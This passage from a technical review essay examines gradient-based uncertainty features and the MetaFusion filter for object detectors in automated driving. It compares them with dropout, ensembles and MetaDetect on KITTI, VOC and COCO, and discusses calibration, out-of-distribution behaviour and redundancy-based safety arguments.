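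On KITTI, the first feature chosen was the score, with an AuROC of 96.6%, and the second was the horizontal position of the box's left edge, which raised AuROC to 97.8%. All the features together reached 98.6%, so that one coordinate supplied more than half of the total improvement. The position of a box's edge doesn't measure the network's uncertainty, so the meta classifier probably learned which parts of KITTI's images have more false detections. With a different camera or on different roads, those false detections might appear elsewhere in the image. MetaDetect includes the coordinates directly and the gradient features do not, which may be why MetaDetect leads on KITTI.

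### Means and easy boxes

For dropout and ensembles, the second model in the main tables receives only standard deviations because, according to the supplement, the mean over several runs does not itself express uncertainty. This is reasonable for comparing uncertainty measures, but it puts the sampling methods at a disadvantage if the aim is to find the best way to judge a box. MetaDetect's inputs include the score and the candidates' averages.

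The supplement's extended YOLOv3 table includes the means, and they change the ranking. On VOC, R-squared rises to 68.33% for dropout and 68.88% for the ensemble, against 62.50% for gradients. On KITTI, the figures are 86.86%, 88.00% and 85.28%. With the means included, both sampling methods beat gradients alone on all three datasets and all three measures. Dropout also took only about 3 milliseconds longer per frame than gradients, which seriously weakens the case for replacing it with them. The results still support combining gradients with sampling, because gradients with only the ensemble's standard deviations reach 71.22% on VOC, compared with 69.60% for dropout and the ensemble together with all their means.

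Some figures in that table differ from those in the paper. Dropout's R-squared on KITTI is 82.10% in the paper but 75.09% in the extended table. The average precision of gradients on COCO is 69.62% in the paper but 66.96% in the table, which puts gradients just behind MetaDetect instead of just ahead. Riedlinger and colleagues do not explain these differences, which are another reason to be cautious about small gaps.

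The choice of boxes also affects the AuROC. The group kept every box scoring above 0.0001 on VOC and KITTI, or 0.01 on COCO, so that the second model could recover real objects with low scores. This left about ten false positives for each true detection on VOC, six on COCO and two on KITTI. Most of these false positives score so low that an ordinary detector would discard them anyway, so part of a high AuROC comes from rejecting them.

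There is evidence that MetaDetect's benefit does not depend on these easy cases. When Schubert and colleagues kept only KITTI boxes with scores of at least 0.5, MetaDetect raised AuROC from 91.8% to 96.4%, a larger gain than at lower thresholds. The gradient papers do not break down their results by score in this way.

### Whether the gradients themselves matter

Conor Igoe and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University doubted that gradients add anything of their own. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* they took publicly available image classifiers, each trained on one of three small datasets, and tested how well various scores could recognise images from the other two. The best gradient-based score had an average AuROC of 0.926. Two simple functions of the class probabilities, which use no gradients, reached 0.933 and 0.935. These differences are small compared with the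 variation between dataset pairs (standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.06), so the result is better read as a tie, although the gradient-based score needs more computation.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the probabilities alone were no longer enough. The best gradient score reached 0.864, while multiplying the size of the last layer's features by the energy score gave 0.879. Igoe and colleagues concluded that gradient scores work because they combine feature size with the output, as the factorisation of the last-layer gradient implies, and that one can combine the two directly.

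Part of this argument carries over to detectors. When a box has several candidates, the last-layer gradient in YOLOv3 is a sum with one term per candidate, and its squared length is

‖G‖² = Σ_k Σ_l (δ_k · δ_l)(h_k · h_l)

where h_k is the list of features at candidate k's position and δ_k the derivative of the loss with respect to that candidate's raw outputs. The length now also depends on how similar the candidates' features are to each other. But a program could still calculate it from features and outputs, without sending anything back through the network.

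The detector's output, however, does not contain the features h, and the supplement's tests show that this makes a difference. Adding gradients to the box's full output raised R-squared from 86.34% to 87.83% on KITTI and from 60.67% to 65.24% on VOC. The full output describes only one box, whereas MetaDetect summarises the candidates, but adding gradients to MetaDetect brought almost the same improvement on VOC, from 60.36% to 65.08%. Gradients therefore gave the second model information that it could not get from the output features it had, even when those features summarised the candidates.

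This counters the claim that the output is enough, at least for detectors, but the features h might do just as well without gradients. Testing that would require adding the size of h and its similarity between candidates to MetaDetect, then checking whether gradients still improved the result. The group's comparisons don't include such a model.

The classifier results can't settle the matter either, because the tasks are too different. Igoe and colleagues used one number and a threshold to tell whether an image came from an unfamiliar dataset, while the Wuppertal group trained a second model on dozens of features to tell whether a box was correct on images much like the training data. A detector can misplace a box on an ordinary car and still be right about an unusual one. *DrIFT* (2024), a drone-detection dataset, comes closer to Igoe's question by using the candidate-based gradient alongside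 dropout to study what happens when test images differ from training images. For street scenes, the gradient features have not yet been compared with feature size as they were in image classification.

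## Rejecting false detections, and what this offers for safe perception

As well as comparing uncertainty methods, the second model can run inside the detector and filter the boxes sent to the software that plans the car's route. Riedlinger and colleagues call this MetaFusion, a name and idea they took from a 2019 semantic segmentation method that Gottschalk helped develop.

### MetaFusion step by step

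1. Lower the score threshold almost to zero (0.0001 on KITTI), so that a faint pedestrian with a score of 0.05 stays in.
2. Run non-maximum suppression on the remaining boxes, still ranked by score.
3. Compute uncertainty features for each surviving box and let the meta classifier turn them into a probability that the box is correct.
4. Delete the boxes whose probability is below a new threshold.

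An ordinary detector applies its threshold before non-maximum suppression, but applying it afterwards would give the same result, because a box below the threshold can only suppress boxes that score even lower. Step 2 still selects boxes by score, so MetaFusion cannot recover a well-fitting box that a higher-scoring neighbour suppressed.

The group judged the result by mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure for detectors. It is the mean over all classes of average precision, which was already used for the second model. For a detector, though, the simplest version divides by the number of real objects rather than the number of correct boxes, so an object without a box counts as zero.

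Suppose an image contains four pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes, ranked correct, false, correct. Average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 42%. Moving the false box to the end raises it to (1 + 1)/4, or 50%, without any new box. Adding a hundred more false boxes at the end would leave it at 50%. Better ranking therefore raises mAP, but false boxes at the end of the list don't lower it, so detectors usually reach their best mAP with a confidence threshold near zero.

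For YOLOv3, most feature sets improved mAP by 1 to 2 points, and MetaDetect alone raised the maximum by about 2. Dropout only matched the score. Gradients alone reached the same maximum as the score, although the 2021 preprint by Riedlinger and colleagues had reported a gain of 1 to 2 points at its lowest threshold. Gradients led by 1.4 points at a threshold of 0.3 and by 5.2 points at 0.6, but a score of 0.6 and a fitted probability of 0.6 keep different sets of boxes, and the group warns against comparing them at a fixed threshold. The gaps mean that the gradient-based filter is less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

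### The pedestrian test

mAP gives every class the same weight, so it can hide what happens to the people on the road. The group therefore counted errors for pedestrians alone. The 2,000 KITTI test images contain 1,152 of them.

At about 100 misses, gradients alone removed close to 100 of the false positives that the score let through, roughly the same as MetaDetect. Dropout, the ensemble and MetaDetect together removed about 150, and adding gradients brought the total to about 250. The advantage was larger with fewer misses and faded above 200 misses.

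In a similar test in the preprint, with 50 misses allowed, the score left 1,200 false pedestrian detections, gradients left 600 to 700, and gradients combined with MetaDetect and dropout left about 450. At that last rate, a camera taking ten pictures a second would still produce about two false detections every second, before any software compares successive frames.

If missed objects and false detections count equally, the plain score is the best method in the preprint, with about 350 errors in total. The meta classifiers help when a miss is worse than a false detection, as it normally is with pedestrians.

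A "miss" here is probably a correct box that the second model rejected, since the axis in the 2023 figure reads "Meta False Negatives". The count would then leave out any pedestrian for whom the detector proposed no box. The preprint fits this reading, because its misses fall to almost zero at about 1,100 false positives, where the filter rejects very little. Misses could also fall that low because the detector proposed a box for nearly all 1,152 pedestrians, but the paper does not report how many had none.

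A filter cannot recover a person for whom the detector predicted no box. The self-learning gradient uses a predicted box as its label, and MetaDetect computes its metrics from one. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, point out that removing detections can never raise recall, the share of real objects found. MetaFusion gains recall only in its first step, by admitting low-confidence boxes. The filter is then meant to discard as few of the correct ones as possible.

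### Calibration

If a detector's confidence is calibrated, about 30 of every 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.3 are correct. To measure the error, the group sorted boxes into ten bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its share of correct boxes. If boxes between 0.8 and 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.85 but only 60% are correct, the error for that bin is 0.25. The average calibration error is the mean over all bins:

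ACE = (1/B) Σ |acc_i − conf_i|

where B is the number of bins, acc_i the share of correct boxes in bin i and conf_i their average confidence. A more common measure weights each bin by its number of boxes, but here the many easy background boxes would dominate it.

The table gives average calibration errors for YOLOv3 from the *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*.

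| Source of the confidence | VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.114 | 0.034 | 0.227 |
| Second model with entropy | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Second model with MetaDetect | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| Second model with gradients | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| Second model with dropout, ensemble, MetaDetect and gradients | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.043 |

Gradients lower the calibration error on KITTI from 0.227 for the raw score to 0.034, which would matter for planning software that treats a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a detection is correct. But entropy alone gives an even lower error, although it separates true from false boxes less well than the raw score on both COCO and KITTI. The better calibration therefore comes from the second model, which learns from labelled boxes how often each pattern of features goes with a correct detection. The comparison is also uneven because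 the raw score had no second model to correct it.

A well-calibrated model can still filter false detections poorly. About 9% of the YOLOv3 boxes on VOC are correct, so a model that gave every box a confidence of 0.09 would be almost perfectly calibrated but could not separate false boxes from correct ones. According to the supplement's text, all the meta classifiers are better calibrated than the score by at least half an order of magnitude on every measure, but in its table, gradients reduce the error of the worst bin on COCO only from 0.050 to 0.039.

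### Objects the network has never seen

Riedlinger and colleagues left out-of-distribution tests to later work. Maag and Riedlinger, who thank Gottschalk for advice, have since tested gradient-based uncertainty this way in semantic segmentation. They ran a network trained on German street scenes on four datasets with unfamiliar objects, including a sloth crossing a road, and tested whether the uncertainty score was higher on the pixels of those objects. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, or average precision for pixels, in percent.

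| Dataset | Gradients | Entropy | Dropout | Maximized Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 69.3 | 52.0 | 36.8 | 77.9 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 26.9 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 44.3 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 42.8 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 85.5 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 4.9 | 85.1 |

The gradient method did better than dropout on all four datasets and better than entropy on three. But Maximized Entropy, a method by Robin Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, did better than gradients on all four. It retrains the network with extra images of unfamiliar objects, whereas the gradient method works on an already trained network. Even where gradients did better than entropy, they raised many false alarms. On RoadAnomaly21, finding 95% of the unfamiliar pixels meant also flagging 56% of the ordinary ones.

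These results do not carry over directly to the box gradients, because Maag and Riedlinger used a different label for this test. Instead of the predicted class, their label gives each of the C classes an equal share, 1/C. By the usual last-layer formula, the gradient for class i would be (p_i − 1/C)h, which is zero when the network is completely undecided. The formula in their paper has p_i h times a constant instead. They measured its size with an exponent of 0.5, which splits the score into two factors:

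score = constant · (Σ √p_i)² · (Σ √|h_j|)²

The first factor is 1 when one class has all the probability and C when all classes are equally likely, so it behaves much like entropy. The second measures the size of the features. The score therefore combines output uncertainty with feature size, and Igoe and colleagues had already proposed combining the two directly for image classifiers.

The evidence for gradients is stronger in depth estimation, where a network predicts the distance to every pixel. As with box positions, comparing a prediction with itself gives a gradient of zero. In *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025) solved this by mirroring the image, predicting its depth again and mirroring the result back. They used the squared difference between the two predictions as the loss and took its gradient with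 respect to the network's internal features instead of its weights.

To test the method on KITTI, they removed the most uncertain pixels step by step and compared the remaining error with what it would be if they had removed the pixels with the largest actual errors. For a network trained on single-camera video, the gap was 0.53 with gradients, 0.85 with dropout switched on only at test time, and 2.87 with a simple baseline that uses essentially the difference between the two predictions, without gradients. Sending that difference back through the network therefore added a lot of information. But the network was also trained on KITTI, so this is evidence about errors on familiar kinds of road.

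### Other cities, cameras and weather

MetaFusion has another weakness when conditions change, because its second model learns from a particular dataset. For KITTI, the Wuppertal group set aside 2,000 of the 7,481 labelled images at random, then fitted and tested the second model on different parts of those 2,000. In the supplement, the group defends the approach by citing good results on images the second model had not seen. But those images came from the same dataset, so the results do not measure how the method performs with a new camera, in another city or in snow.

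Calibration can fail even if the features keep their meaning. Suppose the second model gives a group of boxes a confidence of 0.8, and on clear days four out of five are correct. If fog doubles the number of false boxes and changes nothing else, only four out of six are correct, or about 67%, but the second model's confidence is still 0.8.

More recent detector studies do test changed conditions, mostly with other uncertainty methods. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, compared three ways of running a detector repeatedly with random parts switched off: single units (dropout), patches of the feature maps, or whole blocks of layers. They used Faster R-CNN and two newer detectors, YOLOv8x and the transformer RT-DETR. Their altered images, from the COCO-O dataset, ranged from bad weather to cartoons, sketches and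 tattoos. As the images became less like ordinary photographs, mAP fell sharply but the entropy of the predictions rose only slightly, so an alarm based on entropy would have greatly understated the drop in accuracy.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, studied images degraded by blur, noise, compression and weather. A detector may return few or no boxes on such images, and an empty list looks the same whether the road is clear or the image is too degraded to show what is on it. They use a separate monitor that measures how far an image is from clean ones, based on the detector's internal features. On the most heavily degraded COCO images, the monitor gave a degraded image a higher score than a clean one 97.14% of the time, compared with 77.65% for the best uncertainty measure taken from detections.

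Unlike MetaFusion, the monitor judges the whole image, so it cannot tell which box is wrong. But it can raise an alarm when there are no boxes, which a filter for boxes cannot do. It was less reliable in real weather. On one dataset, it recognised heavy snow with an AuROC of only 68.85%, or 71.94% after training with artificial weather. Neither of these 2026 studies includes self-learning gradients in its main comparison, so it is unknown whether these gradients would react more strongly to such changes than entropy does.

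### Whether epistemic uncertainty is worth its cost

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues challenge the focus on epistemic uncertainty. They added several uncertainty estimates to a small detector, EfficientDet-D0, and searched for the weighted sum of these estimates that removed the most false detections while keeping 95% of the correct ones. They estimated epistemic uncertainty using dropout with ten samples, and aleatoric uncertainty by training the detector to predict a variance for each box coordinate.

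The best sums relied on entropy and aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic estimate for box position received a weight of 0.03 on KITTI and zero on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset. Dropout also increased the time per image from 35 to 190 milliseconds, so the group advises against computing epistemic estimates. They suspect that most false detections come from noisy images rather than too few training images.

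They did not test gradients, which need no repeated runs and also respond to noise. The Wuppertal group did not compare gradients with a learned variance. An experiment that added gradients to entropy and a learned variance would show whether they improve the filter. Until someone runs it, the advice applies to dropout, but the value of gradients remains an open question.

Their results also show that a filter's value depends on how often the detector makes false detections. On KITTI, the filter removed 72% of false detections and 4.95% of correct ones, but EfficientDet-D0 made about two false detections for every 100 correct ones. At that ratio, the filter would discard about 50 correct boxes for every 14 false ones. By the group's criterion, filtering on KITTI was worthwhile only when a box needed an IoU of 0.8 to count as correct. On BDD100K, where there were about 31 false detections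 per 100 correct ones, it was worthwhile at an IoU of 0.5.

They also took a detector trained on BDD100K and tested it on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, where the filter caught about 44% of false detections. But they list separate optimal weights for CODA, so they apparently tuned the filter with labels from the new scenes, and a car on an unfamiliar road has no such labels.

### Warning signals and safety arguments

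A warning signal can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. If the detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.4, the car can slow down and check the next few frames or another sensor. Becker and colleagues describe their monitor as a signal that could prompt a car to take a new picture or switch models, not as a calibrated prediction of failure.

Proving that a car is safe takes evidence about how often the whole system fails. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Maida Saltagic address this in "Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving ...", a chapter of the 2022 book that Gottschalk co-edited. They argue that direct statistical proof of better-than-human driving is nearly impossible, because it would take more labelled data than is technically and economically feasible. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in n independent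 trials takes about 3n trials without a failure. For one failure in 100 million, that is 300 million trials.

Redundancy seems to offer a way out. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. Engineers could then test each system on about 30,000 cases. But if failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both systems fail is

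P(both fail) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

If two networks each fail with probability p = 1/10,000 and their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, both fail about once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often as if their errors were independent. In experiments, Gottschalk and his co-authors found correlated errors even between networks with different architectures and separate training data. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as different sensors would, lowered the correlation, but not enough to achieve the full reduction in test data that independence would allow.

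By this standard, MetaFusion is a poor second line of defence. Its features come from the same image and network as the detection it checks, and a confidently wrong prediction can produce a small gradient, so the detector and the filter can easily fail together. A second sensor is more likely to fail at different times from the first. Gottschalk also co-developed YOdar, which uses uncertainty to combine camera and radar detections of vehicles.

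In their 2021 preprint, Riedlinger and colleagues, including Gottschalk, said the gradient method was far from ready for use in a car, giving it a "low technology readiness level". They warned that it adds another way for the system to fail, and that wrong confidence estimates could be fatal. They called for extensive testing, including under changed conditions, before it is used in a safety-critical system. The 2023 paper omits this warning, and its experiments still do not include a test under changed conditions.
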